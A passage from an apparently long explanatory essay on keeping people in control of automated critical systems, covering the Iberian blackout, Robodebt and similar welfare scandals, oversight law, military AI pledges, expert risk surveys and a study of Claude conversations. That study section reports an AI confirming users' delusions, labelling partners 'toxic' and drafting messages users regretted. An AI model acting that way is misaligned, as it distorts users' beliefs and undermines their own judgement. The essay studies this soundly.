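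During the Iberian blackout, operators trying to restore power to Spain's nuclear plants had to repeat the steps many times, according to the *Summary Report on the Events and Actions of the NPPs* (2026) from CSN, the Spanish nuclear regulator. Their procedures assumed a local failure, not a nationwide one. The Trillo nuclear plant got outside power back at 14:03 but lost it four times before it returned for good at 20:28. heise online's *Blackout on the Iberian Peninsula* reports that some of the plants meant to start without outside power failed to do so. Even so, Power Peak Digest reports that operators had restored Portugal's transmission grid by 00:22 and Spain's by 04:00 the next day.

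Software that followed Spain's written procedures exactly would have met the same failures and needed some way to work out what to try next. AI could in principle learn to do this in a simulator, as the agents at Fadhili learned to run their unit. But designers would have to foresee a blackout of this kind to simulate it, and the people who wrote Spain's procedures had not planned for one.

### When a person would be too slow

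The same blackout is also evidence for fully automating some decisions. Automatic equipment disconnected Spain and Portugal from the rest of the European grid before the collapse could spread, and other countries were barely affected. The four Spanish nuclear reactors that were running shut down automatically. Reactors still need cooling after they stop, and all seven of Spain's reactors had lost outside power, so emergency diesel generators started automatically. One generator at Trillo failed to start, and a spare took over without intervention. CSN concluded that nuclear safety was never compromised.

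Requiring an operator to approve each of these steps would have added delay and probably nothing else. The investigators want more automation for the same reason, and according to heise online, they recommend replacing manual switching on the grid. The 2010 crash and Knight's losses also support automation, since one market had an automatic stop during the crash and Knight, a broker, needed one.

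None of this takes control away from people in the sense that Chin and colleagues use. Engineers choose the limit at which a reactor shuts down, test it and can change it later. They make the decision in advance, when they have time to think, and the equipment only carries it out.

Automatic protection depends on how well its designers anticipated what could go wrong. In Spain, generators disconnected to protect themselves, and together the disconnections brought down the grid. At AWS, health checks removed equipment that was working. A reactor can usually stop safely, and a stock exchange can stop for a few seconds without much harm. But each generator that stops makes it harder for the others on the grid to keep running, so engineers have to set its protection with the whole grid in mind.

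An AI that monitored the entire grid might manage this better than thousands of separate devices with fixed settings. It might have detected the rising voltage and connected the idle reactors within a second. However, the investigators think existing technology could provide their recommended remedies, including generators that respond to changes in voltage. Simple devices are also easier to trust, because an engineer can test a fixed limit directly but cannot test a learning system in every situation it might encounter. At Fadhili, the companies used both: AI optimizes efficiency within limits that simpler equipment enforces.

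### What people need for a recovery

People in Spain had about half a minute to prevent the blackout and more than 15 hours to repair it. They were too slow to be much help in preventing it, but their speed mattered much less during the repair. The fastest decisions in a critical system could therefore be automated while people are still needed to restore it after a failure.

People responding to a failure need tools that work when the system doesn't. The AWS engineers lost some tools that depended on the broken database, and for almost three hours customers could not use the support website to report problems. Experts in a grid control room may also be able to do little if they cannot reach the power stations. In Spain, a nuclear inspector at the Almaraz plant had no telephone contact with the regulator's emergency room until 21:35, nine hours after the grid collapsed. Some plants also had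 trouble locating relief staff.

Operators also need equipment they can run without the automation. AWS staff could write the missing address by hand. Staff in Stavanger will be able to control Yggdrasil's platforms only while their connection works, and two of the platforms will normally have nobody aboard to open a valve. Interlocks and automatic shutdowns have to be especially reliable on a normally unstaffed platform, because anyone sent to help has to travel there by helicopter.

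The knowledge of how to restart a power grid after a total blackout is probably the hardest thing to preserve. If a country has a total blackout once every 50 years on average, an operator with a 30-year career has about a 55% chance of never seeing one. Even without AI, operators who never see one have to learn nearly everything they know about a restart from exercises or older colleagues, and Koch writes that experienced staff in the energy industry are retiring faster than they can pass on what they know.

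The investigators recommend testing black-start plants at least every three years, according to Digital Substation. The tests would reveal plants that cannot start and give crews some practice. A useful exercise would also include failed attempts, bad telephone lines and a total blackout, since operators faced all three in 2025.

Such exercises are fairly cheap when the staff are already employed for other work. The people who restarted the Spanish and Portuguese grids normally ran control rooms and power stations, so nobody had to justify employing them for an event that may come once in a career. If AI took over the ordinary work, the owners would have to pay for a separate restart crew and justify that cost every year, including years without a blackout.

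## Automated decisions in government: inquiries, audits and law

A benefits agency's failures can go unnoticed for years, unlike a national blackout, which is obvious within seconds. The agency's computers keep running normally, and each person it harms gets a separate letter and may assume the mistake is their own. Public inquiries into such failures give the most detailed evidence of what happens when a government removes its staff from decisions about individuals.

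### How Robodebt worked

Australians who received unemployment or student benefits had to report their earnings every fortnight, and the law based each payment on that fortnight's income. Employers reported the same earnings to the tax office, but often only as a total for the year. Between 2015 and 2019, in a scheme that became known as Robodebt, the government used these totals to look for people who had reported too little. A royal commission, a public inquiry that can compel witnesses to testify, reported on the scheme in 2023. Tasmanian Times' *Report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* (2023) reprints the commission's overview.

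The program divided the employer's total evenly among the fortnights in the period the employer had given, which was often the whole year. If the average was too high for the benefit a person had received, and the person did not explain the difference, the program recorded a debt.

A hypothetical student earns A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then leaves work to study and claims a benefit of A$500 a fortnight. The benefit falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned above A$200.

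| Per fortnight | First half of the year | Second half of the year |
|---|---|---|
| Actual earnings | A$2,000 | A$0 |
| Earnings according to the program | A$1,000 | A$1,000 |
| Benefit the student received | None | A$500 |
| Correct benefit according to the program | None | A$100 |

Over the 13 fortnights of study, the supposed overpayment is A$5,200, and a 10% penalty raises the debt to A$5,720. The student owes nothing. The employer's total and every fortnightly report were correct, but the program wrongly treated the pay as steady. The Conversation's *Why robodebt's use of income averaging lacked basic common sense* notes that this assumption suits students particularly badly, because the tax year and the academic year don't coincide.

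Something similar happened to Deanna Amato, who moved from full-time to casual work when she began studying. Averaging made her income while on benefits look almost four times as high as it was, and the agency, Centrelink, claimed she owed about A$3,000. It sent eight letters to an old address, according to Victoria Legal Aid, and she learned of the debt only when it took her tax refund. Centrelink asked her employer for payslips only after she sued, and found that it had overpaid her by A$1.48. Her lawyers, who describe the case in Browne and Brumby-Rendell (2020), *An in-depth look at our robo-debt test case*, later discovered that Centrelink's own calculations showed it had underpaid her by more than A$480.

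### What the staff stopped checking

For years before Robodebt, Centrelink compared its records with the tax office's, and its staff examined about 20,000 of the most suspicious cases a year. An officer read the file, contacted the person and, if that didn't settle the matter, asked the employer for details. Under Robodebt, a mismatch that had previously been a reason to investigate became enough to establish a debt.

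The recipients now had to do the investigating. They needed payslips up to five years old, although the department's website had told people to keep them for only six months. Some of their employers had closed. Officials left the compliance team's telephone number off the letters so that people would respond online.

By late 2016 the department was sending 20,000 letters a week, as many as its staff had once handled in a year. Only about 40% of people had made contact in its trials, so the department could have foreseen that averaging would decide most cases. By the end of January 2017, it had used averaging to raise debts against 99,404 people, or 76% of those who had gone through the online system.

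The government expected the package that included Robodebt to save A$1.7 billion over five years, and most of that saving depended on removing staff from the process. The royal commission called the removal of the human element "a key factor in the harm it did", according to IDM's *Robodebt report highlights automation risk*.

### How officials dealt with objections

People who objected were often told that Centrelink would not reconsider their debts without payslips or bank statements. Only 1.1% of debts received a formal internal review, according to Browne and Brumby-Rendell, and many reviewers used averaging again.

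Some people appealed to a tribunal, and several of its members ruled that income averaging alone could not prove a debt. The department did not appeal these rulings. It corrected the debts of the people who had won and went on averaging everyone else's income. The tribunal did not publish decisions at that level, so other people had little chance of learning about them.

Government lawyers warned in 2014 that averaging might not be lawful. The proposal that went to cabinet the next year did not mention averaging and stated that no new legislation was needed. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) found that one official had intentionally misled colleagues preparing that proposal, and that another had intentionally misled the Ombudsman, who handles complaints against the government, in 2017. It cleared four other people. The Ombudsman had accepted in a report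 that the scheme followed the law, and ministers then quoted that report against their critics.

The courts ended the scheme only after a second lawsuit. When Madeleine Masterton sued, Centrelink recalculated her debt as zero, and the government argued that the court had nothing left to decide. Her lawyers also brought Amato's case, and in November 2019 the government conceded that Amato's debt was unlawful.

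The Australian government refunded A$746 million to about 381,000 people affected by the robodebt scheme and cancelled debts of A$1.751 billion. Compensation took longer. People received about A$112 million in 2022, and the Federal Court approved another A$475 million in June 2026, according to Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement*. About 125,000 people will share the new settlement, an average of A$3,800 each, according to The New Daily's *Australia's biggest class action settlement approved* (2026). Anyone who wants an individual assessment will wait until at least mid-2028. No payment can repair the worst harm, since the inquiry linked the scheme to at least three suicides, according to TRT World's *Australia to pay $310 million to victims of the illegal welfare debt*.

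Robodebt removed staff from ordinary cases but left ministers, lawyers, an ombudsman and a tribunal in place. A compliance officer with Amato's file would probably have noticed that she had stopped working full time. But the people who remained had the power to stop the scheme, and several knew enough to do so. Removing staff explains why there were so many errors, but the conduct of senior officials better explains why the errors continued for three years after newspapers reported them.

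### Michigan and the Netherlands

Michigan's unemployment agency let a program decide who had committed fraud. From October 2013 its system, MiDAS, sent a questionnaire to people with suspicious claims. If someone didn't return it, or ticked certain answers, the program made a finding of fraud, according to the ruling in FindLaw's *Cahoo v. SAS Institute*. The agency stopped this in August 2015 and reviewed the old findings that nobody had appealed. Michigan Talent Investment Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017) gives the results:

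| | Program decided alone | Program passed the case to an investigator |
|---|---|---|
| Cases reviewed | 40,195 | 22,589 |
| Fraud findings reversed | 85% | 44% |

The investigators probably helped, although the program may have sent them stronger cases. The agency still withdrew nearly half of the findings they were involved in. Partway through reviewing those findings, it reported that 72% of reversals came from averaging wages over a whole quarter (Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency, *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations*, 2017). Robodebt made the same mistake over a longer period. Michigan's staff made it too because averaging was the agency's practice.

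Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency said most people whose fraud findings were reversed had still received benefits they weren't entitled to, but hadn't meant to cheat. A program can calculate an overpayment from wage records, but it can infer almost nothing about intent from an unreturned form. The state agreed to pay about 3,000 people $20 million (Carr, 2024, *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's Faulty Automated System Finally Settled*).

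The Dutch childcare-benefit scandal is a warning against putting too much faith in officials. The tax authority wrongly accused tens of thousands of parents of fraud and treated dual nationality as a sign of risk, according to DutchNews' *Childcare benefit report slams failings which ruined lives* (2024). Software helped choose whom to investigate, but people made the decisions. A witness quoted in NL Times' *Dutch gov't severely criticized in parliamentary hearings on benefits scandal* (2023) said, "Someone purposefully made that decision". Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) found that the officials who checked high-risk applications were not told why the software had picked those applications.

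Dutch parents could lose a whole year's benefit over a small error, and the courts upheld this for years. The Dutch House of Representatives' *Parliamentary committee of inquiry into Fraud Policy and Public Service Provision* concluded that cabinet, parliament, agencies and judges had all failed.

The compensation scheme then erred in the opposite direction. The government paid 44,000 people, but at least 20,000 of them were not victims, according to officials and documents cited in NL Times' *Some 20,000 parents wrongly compensated as victims of benefits scandal, sources say* (2026). If that is right, at least €600 million went to the wrong people, since each received at least €30,000. The total by the end of 2025 was just over €1.7 billion, according to a government answer published by the Eerste Kamer (2026), the Dutch senate. A flat minimum payment was a humane response to people who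 had waited years, but it shows how hard it is to sort individual cases after a mass error.

### Which faults better AI would cure

Robodebt and MiDAS followed fixed rules that a person could have written on a few sheets of paper. The Dutch software was more advanced because it learned from past cases, but it was still far simpler than today's AI.

An AI agent could now do much of the work that Centrelink took away from its officers. It could ask an employer for payslips, notice that a student had left work in December, and explain a debt by phone. No agency could afford enough staff to do this for 20,000 people a week. For ordinary errors of fact, better AI might restore the checks that cheaper automation removed.

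A more capable system would not have fixed the other problems. Lawyers told the department that averaging was legally doubtful, and officials kept the warning from cabinet. They could have done the same with a warning from an AI adviser. Requiring people to disprove their debts was also a policy, and a more capable system might have enforced it more effectively, for example by learning which people were likely to pay without arguing.

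*The flawed algorithm at the heart of Robodebt* (Murray, Cheong and Paterson, 2023) describes the harm as entirely predictable because the algorithm was so simple. That simplicity also helped to end the scheme, because Amato's lawyers had to discredit only one rule to defeat every debt based on it. If an AI had weighed each person's records separately, each debt might have come with its own plausible explanation. To show a pattern, lawyers would then have needed evidence from thousands of cases, which only the department would have had.

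The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended that the government publish the rules and algorithms it uses, offer a clear way to challenge decisions, and consider a body to audit automated systems. Progress has been slow. An opinion piece in The New Daily (2026) complained that nothing had changed, and described a newer Australian system where reviewers can only send a case back to the system for a new decision. Such a review could correct a wrong date of birth but not a flaw in the system's reasoning. Carney, a former tribunal member who criticised income averaging early on, is more positive about the reforms in *Access to Welfare Justice after the Robodebt Royal Commission*, but thinks they do little about the deeper causes.

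### What automation can do better than officials

Human officials can be arbitrary too. In *Refugee Roulette* (2007), Ramji-Nogales, Schoenholtz and Schrag compared how US judges decided asylum claims. In the Miami immigration court, one judge granted asylum to 5% of Colombian applicants and another to 88%. Differences between the cases could hardly explain such a gap. A program would at least give two people with identical files the same answer.

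Complicated rules also lead to mistakes. The Netherlands Court of Audit estimated in *Errors in WIA benefits* (2025) that at least 16,385 people received too little incapacity benefit and at least 12,000 received too much. Those who received too little lost €2,745 on average. Well-tested software could prevent any of these errors that staff caused by applying the rules inconsistently.

Speed also matters, because even a correct decision may come too late to help someone pay the rent. Since 2019, Estonia has used birth records to offer family benefits without waiting for parents to apply. When the software makes a mistake, wrongly stopping a payment can do more harm than wrongly offering one, because a family may be unable to buy food, whereas the state only loses some money.

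This difference suggests that software could be allowed to grant a benefit on its own, but only a person could refuse or withdraw one. Most applicants would get a faster answer, and staff would have more time for difficult cases. But this rule would do little for people whom the software wrongly referred to a biased official, and a government that wanted savings would object that it automates only the decisions that spend money.

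### Whether a human reviewer helps

Many governments have responded to such scandals by requiring a person to review what an algorithm recommends. Ben Green examined 41 of these policies in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (2021) and found that they rely, without evidence, on people being able to do the job. Automation bias is one reason to doubt that people can. The policies may even do harm, because they make faulty algorithms look safe and allow agencies and their suppliers to blame the reviewer.

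Green would make agencies responsible for showing that an algorithm is suitable for the decision and that their proposed form of oversight works in practice. The public would have to be able to examine the case before the agency could go ahead. If Australia had done this, somebody outside the department would probably have asked about averaging in 2015. But the proposal depends on agencies telling the truth, and Australian officials did not tell the truth even to the Ombudsman.

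Spain's VioGén system is a common example of weak human review. Police officers enter a woman's answers about a violent partner, and the software rates the risk that he will attack her again. The rating influences how much protection she gets. Officers may raise the rating, but they left it unchanged in 95% of cases, according to an external audit by the Eticas Foundation (2022), a Spanish group that studies algorithms.

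The officers' 95% rate of agreement with the software does not by itself prove that they were careless. If the software were right 95% of the time, perfect reviewers would agree with it 95% of the time. The officers' performance depends on whether the 5% of ratings they changed were the wrong ones. Satariano and Toll Pifarré reported in the *New York Times* (2024) that, of 98 women who were killed, the system had rated 55 at negligible or low risk. That is disturbing, but most women in the system have low ratings, so some deaths among them would be likely even with a good formula. To judge the officers, researchers would need to know what information they had in those 55 cases that the software lacked.

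Other evidence is more encouraging. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) studied a child-abuse hotline in Pennsylvania where a technical fault had caused software to show staff some wrong risk scores. The staff were less likely to follow the wrong scores than the right ones. *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (Alon-Barkat and Busuioc, 2023) reports three experiments in the Netherlands, one of them with 1,345 civil servants. People were no more inclined to follow an algorithm's advice than a human expert's. In one experiment with ordinary citizens, they followed advice more readily when it matched a stereotype, whether it came from an algorithm or a human expert. The civil servants did not, perhaps because the childcare scandal had just made them wary.

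The hotline staff had heard the call and could look at the family's records, so they had other information to compare with the score. The Dutch officials had a flagged file but no explanation of why it was flagged. Reviewers are probably useful when they have their own information, enough time, and permission to disagree.

Time is the easiest of these to cut. An agency that makes 20,000 decisions a week needs about 185 full-time reviewers if each review takes 20 minutes, but only nine or ten if each takes one minute. In either case, the agency could tell parliament that a person reviews every decision.

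### How the law keeps people in decisions

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly serious effects on them. It makes exceptions for explicit consent, for contracts that require such decisions, and for decisions that a national law authorises with suitable safeguards. Article 22 therefore restricts government agencies more than parliaments, which can pass laws authorising such decisions.

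Because the rule covers only decisions based "solely" on automated processing, the agency with ten reviewers could avoid it. The EU's Court of Justice made evasion harder in December 2023, in a case about the German credit-rating company SCHUFA. It held that calculating a score can itself be an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on it, so the rule still applies when a bank clerk merely passes on the result.

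Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires companies to build high-risk AI systems so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, keep automation bias in mind, override them and stop them. Under Article 26, organisations that use the systems must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. High-risk uses include deciding who gets public benefits and assessing who may become a victim of crime.

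These rules were due to apply from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed a delay, and in May 2026 negotiators for the EU's parliament and governments agreed to move the date to 2 December 2027 for uses such as benefits and policing. For AI built into regulated products, such as medical devices, the date is August 2028.

A European version of Robodebt might not be covered by Article 14 of the AI Act, because the Act's preamble excludes software that only carries out rules written by people, and Robodebt's averaging was such a rule. Article 22 of the GDPR would still apply, since it covers any automated processing of personal data. Agencies could therefore have an incentive to use a crude program rather than a more careful AI system, because the crude program might carry fewer duties.

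The United Kingdom has loosened its version of Article 22. Under the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, organisations may generally make significant decisions by software alone, unless they use sensitive data such as health records. They must tell people about the decision, let them contest it, and provide human intervention on request. The Act counts a decision as solely automated if no person had "meaningful" involvement, so a token signature should not be enough to avoid these duties.

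Under the British approach, a person reviews a decision after a complaint instead of checking it before it is made. This is cheaper and may work well for confident people with good records. But very few Robodebts received a formal review, and the people least able to complain suffered most. A right to human review on request protects few people unless the agency also checks cases nobody has complained about.

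### Promises about war

Governments have been more willing to promise human control over weapons than over decisions about benefits. In November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that people, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. After Donald Trump and Xi met in November 2026, the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said they had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. No written statement from the talks included this agreement, according to Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (November 2026).

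Even a written promise would leave open what "involved" means. The Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons, Directive 3000.09, requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", which may not require a person to approve every shot. In *+972 Magazine*, Yuval Abraham (2024) reported that Israeli officers had spent about 20 seconds on each target that an AI system called Lavender recommended in Gaza, mostly to check that the target was a man. The Israeli military denied that AI identified its targets and said analysts examined each target independently. If Abraham's sources are right, people were involved in every decision but had almost no effect on it.

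Such promises are also hard to verify. Inspectors can count missiles, but the site of a strike doesn't show whether an officer considered it for an hour or approved it immediately. The nuclear promise is more credible because both governments have a strong interest in keeping control of that decision and rarely have to make it in seconds, whereas in air defence a commander who waits for approval may lose the ship.

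### An AI minister and government agents

In September 2025 Albania's prime minister, Edi Rama, appointed an AI system called Diella as a minister. It had started as an assistant that helped people obtain documents on the government's website. Rama said it would take over decisions on public contracts and make them free of corruption. The opposition called the appointment unconstitutional. The decree behind the appointment made Rama responsible for Diella's creation and operation, so a person was still legally responsible for what it did.

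Three months later, prosecutors had the director and deputy director of the state agency that developed Diella put under house arrest on suspicion of rigging tenders. The arrests do not show that Diella made any corrupt decision. Software cannot be bribed because it has no use for money, but the people who write its instructions, choose its data and describe what the state wants to buy can be. A corrupt official could write a tender that only one company can win, and even an AI that judged the bids fairly would then choose that company.

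Other governments are using AI without giving it an official title. In January 2026 the British government chose Anthropic to help build an assistant for its website, starting with advice for people looking for work. Giving such advice is less risky than stopping someone's benefit, although bad advice could cost a person money.

In April 2026 the United Arab Emirates announced a much larger plan, for AI agents to run half of the government's sectors, services and operations within two years. Its agencies could start with permits and renewals, where mistakes are easy to reverse, and compare the agents' decisions with those of experienced staff before letting them act alone. A fixed deadline makes such gradual testing harder. Robodebt's managers never properly evaluated their trials, and in September 2016 they went from testing the scheme on about 1,000 people to sending 20,000 letters a week.

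## What experts and the public say, and what chat records show

The United Arab Emirates has until 2028 to put AI agents in charge of half of its government's work, so nobody can measure the results yet. Researchers can still ask experts what they expect and the public what it would accept, and study how readily people already let AI decide things for them.

### What 272 experts expect by 2030

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a Delphi study, a survey with several rounds in which participants see one another's anonymous answers and can change their own. The study recruited 272 AI risk specialists from 37 countries, and 214 completed all three rounds between September and November 2025.

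The study covered 24 risks, and experts rated the severity only of those they knew about. For each risk, they divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, according to how likely each level was by 2030. They did this once on the assumption that governments and companies carry on as they are, and again on the assumption that they take cost-effective precautions. These five risks had the highest average severity:

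| Risk | Average severity (1–5) | Chance of catastrophe | Chance with precautions |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI with dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% | 12% |
| Competition between AI developers or states | 3.49 | 16.6% | 7% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% | 12% |
| Concentration of power | 3.47 | 18.0% | 11% |
| False or misleading information | 3.44 | 12.8% | 5–10% |

"Loss of human agency and autonomy", which covers people delegating key decisions to AI, was not in the top five, so its average severity was at most 3.44. With precautions, the experts put its chance of catastrophe at between 5% and 10%. They were therefore less worried about it than about weapons, but the chance they gave it is still higher than most engineers would accept for a bridge collapse.

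In this study, a catastrophe could be more than a million deaths, a loss of at least $100 billion, or something harder to measure, such as the collapse of democracy worldwide. One participant pointed out that if a million software engineers earning $100,000 each lost a year's work, the loss would count as catastrophic even if society were flourishing overall.

The experts also interpreted the same risk differently. One, citing gradual disempowerment, gave loss of agency a 10% chance of catastrophe, or 5% with precautions. Another was thinking of suicides among people who rely on AI for emotional support. The average combines both concerns, though only the first has much to do with who runs critical systems.

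The percentages are probably too high. Saeri and colleagues note that specialists often give extreme outcomes much higher probabilities than forecasters with good records do, and that people who volunteer for such a survey may be unusually worried. The study is better evidence of how specialists rank the dangers than of how likely each danger is.

### Why a slow loss scores low

Overreliance on AI ranked twentieth of the 24 risks for severity. But when Saeri and colleagues asked all the experts to pick the three risks that most concerned them, it ranked eighth. The researchers offer two possible reasons. Everyone answered the second question, including people with no expertise in overreliance, and risks outside one's own field may seem more alarming. The experts may also have cared about something the severity scale didn't measure.

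The scale covers ten types of harm, including deaths, financial loss, damage to infrastructure and violations of rights, but not the loss of a skill or of the ability to take back control. If a country's grid operators forgot how to restart the grid, that would not count as harm on the scale until there was a blackout. An expert who chose overreliance as a top concern described a gradual erosion of judgement that "evolves silently" and is very hard to reverse once institutions depend on AI.

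The five-year horizon makes this problem worse. In the hypothetical control room where one of ten experienced operators retires each year, nobody can restart the grid by hand after ten years. Suppose total blackouts happen once every 50 years on average and two operators work each shift. The chance that a blackout in the first five years hits a shift that cannot restart the grid is under 1%. An expert asked about harm by 2030 could correctly give that low figure, even though half of the experienced operators would be gone by then and the rest would retire over the next five years.

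Saeri and colleagues chose a five-year horizon because experts could still base their answers on visible trends, while answers about the next 10 to 15 years would have been much more uncertain. That is sensible, but a slow loss may be easiest to prevent before it does visible harm. One participant expected people to neglect the loss of human agency over the next five years, even though "all the leverage for avoiding the worst case scenarios" might lie in that period. In a future survey, researchers could keep the five-year horizon but ask about abilities instead of harm, for example how many grid operators in 2030 will have practised a manual restart in the previous year.

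The panel's members were experts on AI risk, not necessarily on running critical systems. They rated information, finance and national security as the most vulnerable sectors. The ratings put railways and power grids in the same category as shops and warehouses, so they don't show what the experts thought about grids in particular.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which more than 100 experts wrote under the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, treats loss of control and human autonomy as separate subjects. It defines loss of control as AI systems operating outside anyone's control, with no clear way to regain it. In February 2026, the experts judged that AI systems lacked the abilities for this but were getting better at relevant tasks, such as working without supervision. AI has improved considerably since then. On autonomy, the experts pointed to early evidence that relying on AI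 can weaken critical thinking and encourage automation bias.

These two subjects only partly cover the worry about critical systems. Suppose a benefits agency's AI does what ministers told it to do, but claimants have no effective way to challenge its decisions. The claimants have lost one of the roles people play in the system, even though the AI is under control and they may think as critically as ever.

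### Which decisions people want to keep

Public opinion seems to depend on whether AI helps with a decision or makes it. In a survey of about 11,000 American adults for the Pew Research Center's *AI in Hiring and Evaluating Workers* (2023), 71% opposed employers using AI to make final hiring decisions and 7% favoured it. Fewer people, 41%, opposed employers using AI to review job applications, and 28% favoured it.

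This is close to the distinction that Parasuraman and colleagues drew between analysing information and deciding. But it may reassure people more than it should. If AI rejects 950 of 1,000 applicants and a manager chooses from the remaining 50, a person makes the final decision, but AI has made most of the rejections.

Pew ran that survey in December 2022, within weeks of ChatGPT's release, so opinions may have changed since. Its later report *How Americans View AI and Its Impact on People and Society* (2025) found that half of American adults were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life. Most adults rejected any role for AI in advising people about their faith, but most accepted at least a small role in looking for fraud in benefit claims.

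A question about "looking for fraud" doesn't separate finding suspicious cases from deciding who owes money, so that last answer doesn't mean Americans would accept a scheme like Robodebt. Surveys would be more useful if they asked who should have to prove what, and whether a person should check the case before a payment stops.

Surveys of this kind cannot predict whether people will keep the decisions they say they want to keep, because respondents don't have to pay for the staff or wait longer for an answer. But opinion can affect what happens, since a government that knows 71% of voters oppose something has a reason to ban it.

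### What 1.5 million conversations show

People who object to an employer's AI making decisions about them may still ask their own AI what to do. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for signs of this in 1.5 million consumer conversations with Anthropic's assistant, Claude, from 12 to 19 December 2025. Sharma and McCain worked at Anthropic, and the other two researchers had co-written *Gradual Disempowerment*.

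The researchers define a conversation as disempowering if it gives people false beliefs, leads them to value judgements that are not really their own, or leads them to act against their values. Transcripts rarely show what a person's values are, so the researchers mostly measured the potential for disempowerment. For example, they looked for conversations in which Claude confirmed a user's delusion, declared a partner "toxic", or wrote every message in a romance for the user to send.

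| What the researchers looked for | Share of conversations |
|---|---|
| Severe potential to distort beliefs | 0.076%, or about 1 in 1,300 |
| Signs that a user had adopted a distorted belief | 0.048%, or about 1 in 2,100 |
| Signs that a user had acted against their own values | 0.018%, or about 1 in 5,600 |
| Moderate or severe potential of any kind, in conversations about relationships and lifestyle | About 8% |
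| The same, in conversations about software development | Under 1% |

Severe cases were rare, but they could still affect many people. Sharma and colleagues calculate that if a chatbot had 100 million conversations a day and the same rate of severe cases as Claude, about 76,000 of those conversations would have severe potential to distort beliefs. Some users sent messages that Claude had drafted and immediately regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me".

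These rates are rough. Claude models rated on a scale of none, mild, moderate and severe, and more than 95% of their ratings were within one level of a human's. That is a loose test, because a program that always answered "mild" would be within one level of every rating except "severe". The researchers could detect regret only if a user returned to the same conversation to express it, so they probably missed many cases of actual harm.

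Sharma and colleagues looked for a trend in more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or thumbs down between late 2024 and late 2025. The share with moderate or severe potential rose, particularly after May 2025. It also rose within the riskiest subjects, so a shift towards those subjects cannot fully explain the increase. But people who rate conversations are not typical users, and the mix of people giving ratings may have changed. Better models could also have raised the share. If they made fewer basic mistakes, users would have sent fewer complaints about those mistakes, and troubling conversations would have made up more of the rated ones.

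Users gave a thumbs up more often than average to conversations with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment, and to those in which they had apparently adopted a false belief. They rated conversations well below average when there were signs that they had acted against their values. People seem to notice the harm when they regret something they did, but not when they have come to believe something false, so a company that trained its AI only to earn immediate approval could make this problem worse. Sharma and colleagues tested one of the models that Anthropic uses to score answers during training, and found that its scores neither strongly encouraged nor discouraged disempowering replies.

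### One person's deference and a society's control

The study of Claude conversations would miss much of what could go wrong in a critical system. It counts help with technical tasks as harmless, and its first step filters out purely technical conversations. An engineer who let Claude choose a substation's settings and no longer understood them would probably not appear in the results. Sharma and colleagues also do not count a lost skill as disempowering unless people need it to see the world accurately or to act on their values. Their example is someone who can no longer navigate by the stars but has GPS. That is reasonable for a traveller, but a country whose ships all depended on GPS would want some sailors who could navigate without it.

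People can also keep full control of their own judgement but have no control over the institutions around them. For example, a claimant might understand exactly why the agency's AI stopped a benefit, disagree with it, and write a forceful appeal that nobody reads. This person is not disempowered under the study's definition, which covers people's beliefs, judgements and actions but not whether anyone responds to them.

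Conversely, millions of people could let a chatbot write their love letters while engineers, judges and voters kept firm control of the grid, the courts and the government. A ministry that has dismissed the staff who knew how to do its work can't stop relying on AI overnight, as someone who defers to it about a relationship can.

Private habits could still spread into public institutions. Sharma and colleagues suggest that people working with AI may outcompete people working without it, even if the results reflect the workers' own values less well. Important work would then match what people want less closely, even while people were still doing it. In a benefits office, for example, officials who accept the AI's draft decisions might clear twice as many cases as those who think each one through, and managers might promote them for it. The chat records do not show whether this is happening,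 because they come from consumers and give every conversation equal weight, regardless of how much is at stake.

Records from inside institutions would be better evidence. An agency could log how often its officials depart from the AI's recommendation, how long they spend on each case, and whether their changes turn out to be right. A drop in changes over several years would prove little by itself, because the AI might have improved. To test whether officials still notice mistakes, the agency could add known errors to a small sample of cases and correct them before any decision took effect. If officials caught fewer of those errors each year, they would be losing the ability to oversee the system, and the agency would know this while it still employed people who could teach the others.

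## What would be lost even if the machines did the work well

A benefits agency that tested its officials by planting errors in the AI's decisions might find that they catch almost none and often change decisions the AI got right. It could then save money and make fewer mistakes by removing the officials. If the state also kept looking after people it no longer needed, nobody would need a job for bargaining power. Some philosophers and religious leaders think something would still be lost.

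Whether they are right depends on which kind of participation people give up. People take part in operations by doing the work or watching over it, as Copenhagen's traffic controllers do. They can also help set goals, which means deciding what a system is for, what risks it may take and when to replace it. The reasons for letting citizens choose a railway's goals may not justify keeping its drivers.

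### Who answers for the harm

Matthias argued in *The responsibility gap* (2004) that learning machines can cause harm for which nobody can fairly be blamed. He assumes that people are responsible only for what they control, and that control requires knowing the relevant facts and being able to choose to act differently. With an ordinary product, the instructions pass control from the maker to the user. Someone who burns down a house with a candle is responsible for the fire, but the manufacturer is responsible if the candle explodes. A machine that keeps learning after its sale fits neither case, because its maker cannot predict what it will learn and its user cannot see why it acts as it does.

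Matthias gives the example of office lifts that learn a building's traffic by trial and error. They have to make mistakes to improve, so one might leave an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour even though nobody had done anything wrong. Human supervision is not always possible. A machine that diagnoses lung cancer in remote areas is useful because no pathologist is there to check it.

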